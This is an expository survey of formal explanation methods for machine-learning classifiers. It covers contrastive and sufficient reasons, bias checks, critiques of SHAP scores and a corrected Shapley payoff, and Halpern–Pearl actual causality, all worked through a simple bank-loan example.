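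An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with a few changed pixels that the model labels as a dog. A solver looks for adversarial examples and contrastive reasons in much the same way, by searching for a similar instance with a different decision. The instance is an adversarial example only if the new decision is wrong, which the solver cannot determine from the model's function alone. For an image classifier, a contrastive reason may well be a few pixels, which would reveal a weakness in the model without helping anyone understand the label.

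Advice has to consist of things the person can do. In Liu and Lorini's example, a lender accepts only employed people who are male or own property, so it refuses Alice, a woman who has a job but rents her home. Her contrastive reasons are {gender} and {ownership}. She can use ownership as advice and gender as grounds for a complaint. A contrastive reason also assumes that everything else stays the same, but even a feasible change may have side effects. If B becomes a citizen but his salary drops below €3,000 in the meantime, the bank will refuse him again.

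### Changes that come with a guarantee

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) address this problem with their conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which has three parts: the features to change, a witness with their new values, and a support, the set of features that must keep their present values. The other features can vary without affecting the new decision. They use the same function as the loan example, and one of their explanations for B is that he will get the loan if he becomes a citizen and keeps his high salary, whatever happens to his job. Another is that he will get it if he finds a permanent job, whatever happens to his salary and citizenship.

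To compute such an explanation, the program finds a contrastive reason and its witness, then a sufficient reason for the witness's decision. That sufficient reason always includes every changed feature. If it left one out, restoring that feature's original value would still give the new decision with fewer changes, which is impossible because a contrastive reason is minimal. The program therefore needs to test only the unchanged features, and the ones it keeps form the support. The explanation adds the guarantee to an ordinary contrastive reason without altering which features must change.

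Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using boosted trees and small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons.

| Average per prediction | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features in an ordinary sufficient reason | 9.0 | 19.7 |
| Features to change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Features in the support | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Features free to vary | 58% | 17% |
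| Time in seconds | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The changes are short, but they come with long lists of conditions. For 22% of the network predictions, no feature was free to vary, so the guarantee covered only the witness itself. Choosing a witness further from the decision boundary reduced this share to 12%. The guarantee also depends on the witness's particular values. For trees, each value stands for a whole interval between two thresholds, but for a network, a guarantee at a salary of €3,200 does not automatically extend to €3,300.

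Listing all the closest instances with a different decision, as the Stalnaker-Lewis analysis requires, was much slower. On the trees, 428 of the 3,755 runs hit the five-minute limit, and one completed run listed 17,697 instances.

Ignatiev and colleagues also ran tools that return a single instance. Wachter's method found a valid instance for about nine predictions in ten and changed about 20 features on average. Judging it by that count is a little unfair, since it minimises the total size of the changes, not their number. DiCE, a popular tool that they ran with random sampling, did better. For the trees, it changed 2.3 features on average and was faster, but for at least 23% of predictions, one or more of its changes were unnecessary.

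### Biased decisions

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, can change it. Suppose citizenship is the only protected feature in the loan example. The decision to refuse B is then biased, because B would get the loan if B were a citizen, but the decision to refuse A isn't, because A would be refused either way.

Liu and Lorini prove that a decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive reason containing only protected features. B's decision has one, {citizenship}. A's only contrastive reason that involves citizenship also involves salary. By duality, a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. The bank can therefore show that A's decision was unbiased by producing the sufficient reason {job, salary}. It can't do the same for B, because the only sufficient reason for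 that decision includes citizenship.

Checking a decision for bias takes a single solver call, which fixes the unprotected features, lets the protected ones vary and searches for a different decision. This is far easier than finding out whether citizenship is relevant, but it is a narrower test. A's refusal is unbiased even though the rule that produced it treats citizens and non-citizens differently. Lorini therefore also calls a classifier biased if it makes a biased decision about at least one instance. The bank's classifier is biased because its decision about B is.

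Both definitions depend on which inputs someone has marked as protected. If the bank replaced citizenship with country of birth, none of its decisions would count as biased until someone marked country of birth as protected too.

### "Other things being equal" as an operator

The definitions so far all concern instances that share some feature values with the applicant. Liu and Lorini express this with an operator from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. For a set X of features, [X]φ is true of an applicant if φ is true of every instance that has the applicant's values for X. ⟨X⟩φ is true of the applicant if φ is true of at least one such instance. When X contains every feature except the one in question, the operator means "other things being equal".

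| Claim | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacking a job and citizenship guarantees refusal | [job, citizenship] refused | true | true |
| A job alone would change the decision | ⟨salary, citizenship⟩ granted | true | true |
| Citizenship alone would change the decision | ⟨job, salary⟩ granted | false | true |
| Someone gets a biased refusal | ⟨ ⟩(refused ∧ ⟨job, salary⟩ granted) | true | true |

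The empty brackets in the last row fix no features, so they range over all instances. The formula nests one operator inside another, so it can describe the whole classifier and not just one applicant.

A regulator could write a list of requirements in this logic and check whether any classifier could satisfy them all. For a fixed, finite set of features, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the length of the list. If the number of features is unlimited, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class that contains far harder problems than SAT, but it is only NP-complete if the formulas use just the empty brackets. One can always rewrite [X] using empty brackets, but the new formula needs a separate clause for every combination of values in X, which is about a million clauses for 20 yes-or-no features.

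### A query language for explanations

*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) starts from databases, where users write queries in a general language and don't need a new algorithm for each question. Its language, ExplAIner, can express queries about minimal and smallest sufficient reasons, contrastive reasons, and necessary and relevant features. The paper describes a contrastive reason by the features that stay fixed, so it looks for a largest set where this section looks for a smallest. A user can also ask for an instance that gets a different decision with the fewest changes, or one that gets the same decision with the most changes. For B, the second query returns a jobless citizen with a low salary, who differs from B on two features and is still refused.

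An earlier language, FOIL, was both too limited and too hard to evaluate. It could state that one set of fixed values contains another, but it couldn't count. Arenas and colleagues construct two decision trees to show the effect of this limit. In the first, an instance has two sufficient reasons of equal length, so both are smallest. In the second, one reason is a single feature longer. If the reasons are long enough compared with the number of nested quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") in a FOIL formula, the formula cannot distinguish the two cases. So no FOIL formula expresses "this is a smallest sufficient reason" for all decision trees. Other FOIL queries about decision trees cannot be answered with even a polynomial number of SAT calls, on standard assumptions.

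ExplAIner adds a way to compare how many features two sets of values fix, and restricts how users can combine quantifiers. For any given query, checking a proposed answer therefore takes a fixed number of SAT calls, however large the model. Finding an answer takes a polynomial number of calls in a related language, Opt-FOIL. Both results assume that one can quickly check whether a set of fixed values guarantees a decision. This holds for decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit, but for the neural networks of the last section, that check is itself the slow step.

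### When the classifier is a black box

All these methods need the function, which B doesn't have. Liu and Lorini represent a black box as the set of all classifiers that fit what the observer knows, and add a second operator that ranges over this set. The observer knows a claim if it is true of every classifier in the set. For B, the set contains the bank's real rule and the simpler job-only rule from the first section.

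| Claim about B's refusal | Real rule | Job-only rule | Does B know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job and no citizenship guarantee it | true | true | yes |
| No smaller part of that set guarantees it | true | false | no |
| A permanent job would have changed it | true | true | yes |
| It is biased | true | false | no |

B knows a guarantee but doesn't know that it is minimal. He also knows one contrastive reason, so he has reliable advice even without a full explanation.

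Liu and Lorini give a similar example about a conference that accepts or rejects papers automatically, based on significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. An author knows that the system rejects any paper that isn't anonymous, accepts any paper that meets all four criteria, and never rejects a paper for meeting an additional criterion. It accepts her paper, which is significant, original and anonymous but unclear. One system consistent with what she knows requires anonymity plus either originality or clarity, and another requires anonymity plus significance. The paper's three strengths together guarantee acceptance under both systems, but they are not a minimal reason under either, because two of them would be enough. If she then learns that the system accepts every original, anonymous paper, she can rule out the second system. She now knows that a minimal sufficient reason is either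 anonymity alone or anonymity and originality together, but she doesn't know which.

Exhaustive reasoning of this kind is feasible only for small examples. Each row of the table that the observer doesn't know doubles the number of classifiers that fit, and ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰²⁴ classifiers. General facts, such as the one about additional criteria, rule out many classifiers at once. If B can submit a test application identical to his own except for citizenship, that one answer will tell him whether his refusal was biased, however many other features the bank uses. But to confirm a sufficient reason by testing alone, he would have to try every combination of values for the features that the reason doesn't include.

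## Scoring how much each input mattered

A's refusal has two sufficient reasons. The lack of a job is part of both, while the low salary and the lack of citizenship are each part of only one, so the job seems to have mattered most. Many explanation tools turn this kind of judgement into a number for each feature. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in a 2017 paper that had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue that even exact SHAP scores can mislead people, and they propose a replacement.

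### The Shapley value and the SHAP game

SHAP borrows its method from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture in 1953. A game has n players and a payoff function w, which gives a number for every set of players. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which the payoff changes when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all n! orders:

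φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S))

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that Shapley values are the only rule with four properties: the values add up to the total change in payoff, players with interchangeable roles get equal values, a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and when two games are added together, each player's value is the sum of their values in the two games. Lundberg and Lee defended SHAP with a similar uniqueness theorem, which *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) works through in detail. But these theorems take the payoff function as given, and a different payoff function can give different values with the same four properties.

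In an explanation, the features are the players. The payoff for a set S should depend only on the features in S, but a classifier needs a value for every feature before it can produce an output. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that this rules out using the classifier itself as the payoff function. SHAP solves the problem by averaging over the missing features:

w(S) = E[κ(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S]

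A SHAP score is a feature's Shapley value in this game. For the bank, we count a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, and treat all eight rows of the table as equally likely. The payoff for A is then the share of applicants who get a loan among those who match A on the fixed features, and the payoff for B is defined the same way.

| Fixed features | Payoff for A | Payoff for B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 5/8 |
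| job | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| salary | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| citizenship | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| job, salary | 0 | 1/2 |
| job, citizenship | 0 | 0 |
| salary, citizenship | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

A's job comes first in two of the six orders and lowers the payoff by 3/8 each time. In the other four orders it lowers the payoff by 1/2, so its score, the average over all six orders, is −11/24. A's salary lowers the payoff by 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first, by 1/4 in the one order where it comes second, after the job, and by nothing in the other three. Its score is −1/12, and citizenship gets the same score by symmetry. The three scores add up to −5/8, which is A's result of 0 minus the average result of 5/8.

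B's scores are −5/12 for the job, −7/24 for citizenship and +1/12 for the salary. The salary is irrelevant to B's refusal, but SHAP gives it a positive score because a high salary improves an applicant's chances on average.

The scores also depend on who else applies. Suppose only one applicant in ten has a permanent job, while salary and citizenship are still evenly split and all three facts are independent. A's job score shrinks to about −0.09, while salary and citizenship each get about −0.12. The job now ranks last instead of first, although neither A nor the bank's rule has changed. This makes sense if the scores are meant to show how A differs from a typical applicant, who now has no permanent job either.

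With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to average over, so practical tools estimate the scores from samples. Exact methods exist for some models. *Explainability is Not a Game* mentions a polynomial-time algorithm for one kind of logical circuit, and *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on the exact scores of neural networks.

### A relevant feature that scores zero

The main counterexample is a small decision tree. *Explainability is Not a Game* illustrates it with a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts none for those studying humanities or sciences, four for arts students from non-urban households, and seven for arts students from urban households.

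This honours student comes from an urban household and studies sciences, and the model predicts 1. It predicts 1 for all honours students and no others, so honours status is the only relevant feature.

Létoffé and colleagues compute the SHAP scores with all twelve combinations of features equally likely. The average prediction is 17/12. It is 1 for honours students, 5/3 for urban students, and 1/2 for science students, whether or not they are urban. The effect of fixing honours status depends on what is already fixed:

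| Already fixed | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| household | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| field | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
| household and field | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

The products add up to zero because honours students take up fewer activities than the average student but more than the average science student, and the two effects cancel. Household scores about 0.083 and field of study scores −0.5. Someone ranking the features by score would conclude that field of study mattered most and that honours status didn't matter.

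The critics chose the numbers four and seven to produce this cancellation. If the tree predicts two and three activities instead, the reasons for the student's prediction stay the same, but the scores become 0.278 for honours status, 0.028 for household and −0.222 for field of study. Honours status now ranks first, but the irrelevant features still get nonzero scores.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that the trouble also occurs without the sudden jumps in a tree's output. Its example is a Lipschitz-continuous model, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. The model takes two inputs between 0 and 2 and outputs x₁ plus a term that is zero when x₁ = 1. At the point (1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₂ is, so x₂ is irrelevant. But the extra term is lopsided,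 so x₁ gets a SHAP score of 0 and x₂ gets α, which can be any nonzero number the model's designer chooses. Similar examples exist among models that are differentiable any number of times.

### Does this make SHAP misleading?

Létoffé and colleagues argue that a score should be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and that SHAP scores break this rule. The second premise is a matter of arithmetic, and B's salary is enough to establish it. They define a misleading score as one that breaks the rule, so it follows that SHAP scores are misleading. The dispute is therefore about the first premise.

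One argument for it is that SHAP's forerunners, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, promised something similar when they used the same payoff in 2010. They wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and that the scores reflect any effect a feature might have. Honours status affects the student's prediction but gets zero, so the second claim is false on any ordinary reading. The critics concede in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that Štrumbelj and Kononenko never formally defined "influence" or "effect". They also argue that an irrelevant feature deserves no credit, because once the values in a sufficient reason are fixed, the feature can take any value without changing the prediction.

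A defender can reply that SHAP satisfies its axioms, which guarantee something weaker. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states the relevant property, that a feature scores zero if changing it never changes the prediction for any input. Field of study does change the prediction for students outside the honours programme, so the property doesn't require it to score zero.

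The defender can also say that average influence and logical relevance answer different questions. *We need to explain our explanations* shows that valid choices of the Shapley game correspond to "semantically distinct questions". For example, with a high salary, B needs only citizenship to get the loan. SHAP gives the salary credit for this, but logical relevance does not count it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), a preliminary version of the critics' article, rejects a related defence based on the signs of the scores, on the grounds that an irrelevant feature plays no role in producing or changing the prediction. That is true of B's salary if only minimal changes are considered, but B would still be worse off without it.

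The counterexamples rule out a common way of reading the scores. An auditor can't conclude from a zero score for citizenship that the bank ignored the applicant's nationality, or from a large score that a feature was part of any reason for the decision. The accompanying chart doesn't show this limitation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of eight Shapley variants, observes that they all produce the same kind of bar chart whatever the payoff. Adding error bars wouldn't reveal it either, because they measure noise in the model or the estimate, not the effect of the choice of payoff. *We need to explain our explanations* proposes attaching a card that states which game produced the scores.

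Létoffé and colleagues also quote He and Shaposhnik, who defend SHAP by pointing to its wide use and its contribution to discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. How much of that work could be wrong depends on how many researchers read the scores as a test of relevance, and the counterexamples don't measure that.

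### How common the failures are

Another objection is that models built to make SHAP fail may be unrepresentative. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a higher score than a relevant one, but it leaves open how such functions are distributed. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives counts for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, each with 16 instances. In the table, "larger" means larger in absolute value.

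| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.5 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature is nonzero while a relevant one is zero | 4.0% | 0.5 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2 |

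Almost all of these 65,536 functions show the mildest failure, as does the bank's own rule. Few fail as badly as the student tree. These frequencies are weak evidence about the models that banks or hospitals train, because most of the functions look nothing like a sensible lending rule.

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) used randomly generated formulas instead of hand-built ones. It compared the features that each tool ranked highest with the ranking given by the degree of responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. On non-monotonic formulas, a tool that estimates Shapley values identified the correct top features 40% of the time with three variables and 15% with ten. KernelSHAP, which also estimates Shapley values, never exceeded 4%. The paper's own tool, designed to approximate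 responsibility, scored 75% and 38%. This test also measures SHAP against a standard it was not designed to meet, but the gap between the two Shapley tools suggests that the estimation method can matter as much as the definition.

### A payoff based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value and replace the payoff:

w(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise.

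A feature now gets credit only in the orders where adding it completes a guarantee. For A, the job does this in the four of six orders where salary or citizenship comes before it. In the other two, the job comes first and whichever feature comes second completes the guarantee. The corrected scores are therefore 2/3 for the job and 1/6 each for salary and citizenship.

| | A, SHAP | A, corrected | B, SHAP | B, corrected |
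|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | −11/24 | 2/3 | −5/12 | 1/2 |
| Salary | −1/12 | 1/6 | +1/12 | 0 |
| Citizenship | −1/12 | 1/6 | −7/24 | 1/2 |

For A, both methods rank the job first and the other two features equal. For B, job and citizenship get equal corrected scores because the guarantee needs both, and salary gets 0. In the student tree, honours status gets 1 and the other features get 0, regardless of the numbers the tree predicts for other students.

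The corrected score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. If adding a feature to some set completes a guarantee, then the enlarged set contains a sufficient reason that includes the feature, so the feature is relevant. Conversely, a relevant feature belongs to some sufficient reason, and adding it to the rest of that reason completes the guarantee. No negative contribution can cancel this positive one, because adding a feature never removes a guarantee.

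Political scientists have used the same construction since 1954, when Shapley and Shubik measured a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. It works equally well when the possible decisions are labels such as "cat" and "dog", which have no meaningful average.

The drawback is that the corrected payoff is zero unless the decision is certain. A's lack of a job alone raises the chance of refusal from 3/8 to 3/4, but the payoff stays at zero. The scores are also never negative, so they can't show that B's salary worked in B's favour. Marques-Silva describes a compromise whose payoff is the probability that the decision stays the same. In the student tree, this gives honours status 1/2 and the other features 0. The compromise doesn't help with yes-or-no decisions. For the bank, it only reverses the signs of the SHAP scores, so B's salary still gets a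 nonzero score. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reports that modifying existing SHAP software can remove some of the known problems with almost no loss of speed.

### The nuSHAP experiment

According to Létoffé and colleagues, nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for the corrected scores. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé therefore built nuSHAP, a prototype that estimates the scores (*The Explanation Game*, 2025). It draws random orders of the features and records which feature completes the guarantee in each. They set it to draw enough orders that each estimate has at least a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the true value.

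Checking each guarantee with a solver would take too long, so nuSHAP checks it only against a sample of instances. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled instance with a different prediction differs from the applicant on at least one feature in the set. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the sample can miss the decisive counterexample. If the bank's sample had no citizen with a high salary and no job, A's citizenship would score zero, just as it became irrelevant when the bank declared such applicants impossible.

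The experiment compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets and five kinds of model, using 50 instances per dataset (20 for the MNIST digit images). Both tools used the samples that SHAP had drawn. The experiment measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature in two rankings, then the top two, and so on down to the top five, halving the weight at each step. These weights add up to 31/32, so even identical rankings score about 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has four features. The overlap therefore couldn't reach 1 with these settings, though Marques-Silva and colleagues find it surprising that it never did.

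For SHAP, the table ranks features by the absolute value of their scores. The "Chance" column gives the expected overlap between two random rankings of that many features.

| Data | Model | Features | Mean overlap | Chance | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
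| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
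| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The overlap between the two tools is well above chance on ten of the eleven datasets, and on iris it is close to the maximum. On spambase and dna, the tools agree far more than unrelated rankings of so many features would. Both papers conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, but this is a fair description only of MNIST. Still, the two methods often disagree about which features matter most, so the choice between them is important.

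These comparisons don't show which tool is right. Marques-Silva and colleagues treat nuSHAP's ranking as the correct one and attribute every difference to SHAP, but they acknowledge that nuSHAP's guarantees hold only for the sampled instances. The cleanest comparisons are on mux6 and corral, which each have six yes-or-no features and therefore 64 possible inputs. The samples contained nearly all of these inputs, and SHAP ran in its exact mode. The differences on these two datasets must therefore come almost entirely from the tools' definitions, and the mean overlaps were 0.69 and 0.50. On MNIST, about 2,900 samples represented every possible image of 784 pixels, so the total disagreement may come as much from the sampling as from either definition.

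The run times are also mixed, with nuSHAP faster on six datasets, including the slowest, and slower on five. Because nuSHAP reused samples that SHAP had already drawn, the comparison may overstate its speed.

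## Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Applicant A can use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causes to find out whether the bank's program turned A down because of salary or nationality, which the reasons and scores described so far don't show. An actual cause is an event that caused an outcome in a particular case, such as one car's faulty brakes causing one accident. General claims, such as "smoking causes cancer", need a different theory.

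Lawyers often use the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example to show where the test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. The but-for test therefore does not count Suzy's throw as a cause.

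### The definition

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and a complete setting of them is called a context. Every other variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. As long as no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the context determines all the values. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a new value and leaves the other equations alone. Recalculating the values then shows what would have happened if that variable had been different.

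Halpern and Pearl published their first definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, the values x of a set X of variables are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

- AC1: the variables in X really had the values x, and the outcome really happened.
- AC2: there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had had the values x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
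- AC3: no proper subset of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that one may hold a set W of variables at their actual values. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 rules out causes with irrelevant parts, such as "he dropped a lit cigarette and sneezed" as a cause of a fire.

Suppose lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match there, and the forest burns down. If the fire needed both, each is a but-for cause. If either would have been enough, the fire is overdetermined. The forest would then still burn without the lightning, whether or not one holds the match fixed, so the lightning alone is not a cause. Removing both prevents the fire, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in this sense.

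The simplest model of the bottle has one variable for each throw and one for the bottle, which shatters if either child throws. This is the forest fire again, so the two throws are jointly the cause. But the model leaves out whose stone arrived first. A better model adds two variables:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws ∧ ¬(Suzy hits)
- bottle shatters = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

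Billy's stone did not in fact hit the bottle. If we freeze "Billy hits" at false and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause by itself. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whatever we freeze, so his throw is not even part of a cause. The causes differ between the two models even though both give the same function from throws to outcome, in which the bottle shatters exactly when at least one child throws.

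### Which test caused A's refusal?

We can treat the bank in the same way. In the simplest model, the decision depends directly on the three inputs and no input depends on another. Freezing the other inputs then has no effect, so AC2 requires only that some new values for X change the decision. AC2 and AC3 together then match the definition of a contrastive reason exactly. A's refusal therefore has two causes: the lack of a job, and the combination of low salary and no citizenship.

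Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use models of this kind and warn that real inputs may not be independent. Suppose A's employer pays EU citizens more than €3,000 and everyone else less. Making A a citizen would also raise A's salary, and A would get the loan. A's lack of citizenship would be a cause by itself, although {citizenship} is not a contrastive reason.

Intermediate variables can break the match even if the inputs are independent. In the job-first program, let F be true if the applicant reaches the citizenship test and fails it. The program refuses applicants who have neither a job nor a high salary, and applicants for whom F is true. A never reached the citizenship test, so F is false. If we hold F at false and give A a high salary, the bank lends, so the low salary is a cause by itself. Making A a citizen changes nothing, so citizenship is not part of any cause.

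In the citizenship-first program, the corresponding variable is whether A failed the salary test, which is false because A never reached that test. Holding it at false makes the lack of citizenship a cause and the low salary irrelevant.

| Model | Causes of A's refusal |
|---|---|
| Inputs and decision only | no job; low salary and no citizenship together |
| Job-first program | no job; low salary |
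| Citizenship-first program | no job; no citizenship |

This gives A an answer that no analysis of the function could give, but someone has to know which program the bank runs.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Changing only her gender would not have helped, since the bank would then have checked her credit, and neither would changing only her credit. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check and make her a man, she gets the loan. Her gender, not her credit score, is therefore a cause of the rejection.

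### Degree of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote decides the outcome, whereas in a 6–5 win every winning vote does. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this difference with the degree of responsibility, 1/(1+k), where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. Those other changes form a contingency set. Something that is not a cause has degree 0.

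"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" uses Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition of a cause. To test a suspected cause under this definition, one may change other variables as well, even to values they never had, provided that the outcome still happens while the suspected cause is in place. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5+1), or 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has degree 1. The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, and in the 6–5 vote they add up to six.

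Under Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' definition, a feature's degree of responsibility with yes-or-no inputs is 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive reason that includes it. In the simplest model of the bank, A's lack of a job has degree 1. Raising A's salary would matter only if A also became a citizen, so A's low salary and lack of citizenship each have degree 1/2. B's job and citizenship each have degree 1, and B's salary has degree 0. Unlike the corrected Shapley scores of the last section, the degree does not depend on how many reasons a feature belongs to.

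The degree of responsibility also depends on the process the model describes. Suzy's throw has degree 1/2 in the simplest model and 1 in the model that records whose stone hit. Under the job-first program, the degree for A's salary rises from 1/2 to 1, and the degree for citizenship drops to 0.

The degree of responsibility also depends on which alternatives the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses an election in which one person controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. If each person must cast all their votes for one candidate, the three votes can never change the outcome, and their owner has degree 0. If the eight votes can be split, for example four to four, that one change makes the three votes decisive, so their owner has degree 1/2. The paper points out that the degree would still be 1/2 if one person had 1,000 votes and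 the other had only one.

Halpern describes a similar problem with legal consequences. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms is enough to kill them, only the first company is a cause under the 2015 definition. Under the earlier definitions, the second company is also a cause if the first could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms instead, but not if the first company's only options were 0 and 100. Under the law, the second company would typically count as a contributor, and Halpern questions whether its status as a cause should depend on what the first company could have done. He suggests using a measure of blame, which also accounts for what the companies knew.

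### Finding the faulty component

The analyses so far mostly treat inputs as causes and assume that the system works as intended. If a system gives the wrong output, the cause may instead be a failed component. Raymond Reiter's consistency-based diagnosis identifies sets of components whose failure would be consistent with the observed behaviour.

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, explains consistency-based diagnosis with a circuit of two gates. An And-gate receives a and b, and an Or-gate receives the And-gate's output and c. With a true, b false and c true, the circuit should output true, but it outputs false. The logical model specifies how each gate behaves if it is healthy, but not if it is faulty. Assuming that both gates are healthy contradicts the observed output. Assuming that only the And-gate is faulty doesn't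 help, since c is true and a healthy Or-gate would still output true. Assuming that the Or-gate is faulty removes the contradiction. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure removes the contradiction, and the only minimal diagnosis here contains just the Or-gate.

To connect this with causation, Bertossi treats the assumptions that the components are healthy as inputs, and the contradiction as the outcome to explain. He finds that a component is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis. The other members of that diagnosis are its contingency set. (He uses the version of causation that allows contingencies, so each component counts as a cause separately.)

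Suppose c comes from a second And-gate, all the inputs to both And-gates are true, and the circuit still outputs false. Either the Or-gate is faulty, or both And-gates are. The Or-gate has degree of responsibility 1 and each And-gate has 1/2, the same values as A's job, salary and citizenship. This is not a coincidence, since Bertossi also applies the method to classifiers, labelling input values as possibly "abnormal" and looking for the changes that would produce the opposite decision.

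Diagnosis needs a statement of how each component should behave. An engineer can write one for a logic gate, or for the part of the bank's software that looks up salaries, but nobody writes one for each neuron in a trained network. If several minimal diagnoses fit the observed behavior, someone still has to inspect the components to find out which failed.

### Steps of a program as causes

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) addresses the question of which actions by interacting programs led to a security breach. It defines causes as sets of program steps taken from a log. In the main example, a user wants to log in to a server and asks three notaries whether the server's encryption key is genuine. An attacker substitutes a different key, and all three notaries wrongly vouch for it. The user accepts the majority's answer and sends the password, which the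 attacker uses to get into the account. Meanwhile, two other users exchange unrelated messages.

The analysis has two phases:

1. Find a minimal initial part of the log that is enough to reproduce the breach when the programs take only those steps. This excludes, for example, the other users' messages after the break-in.
2. Remove steps that only keep a program from getting stuck. The user's program waits for all three notaries, but two false answers are enough for a majority, so the content of the third is irrelevant.

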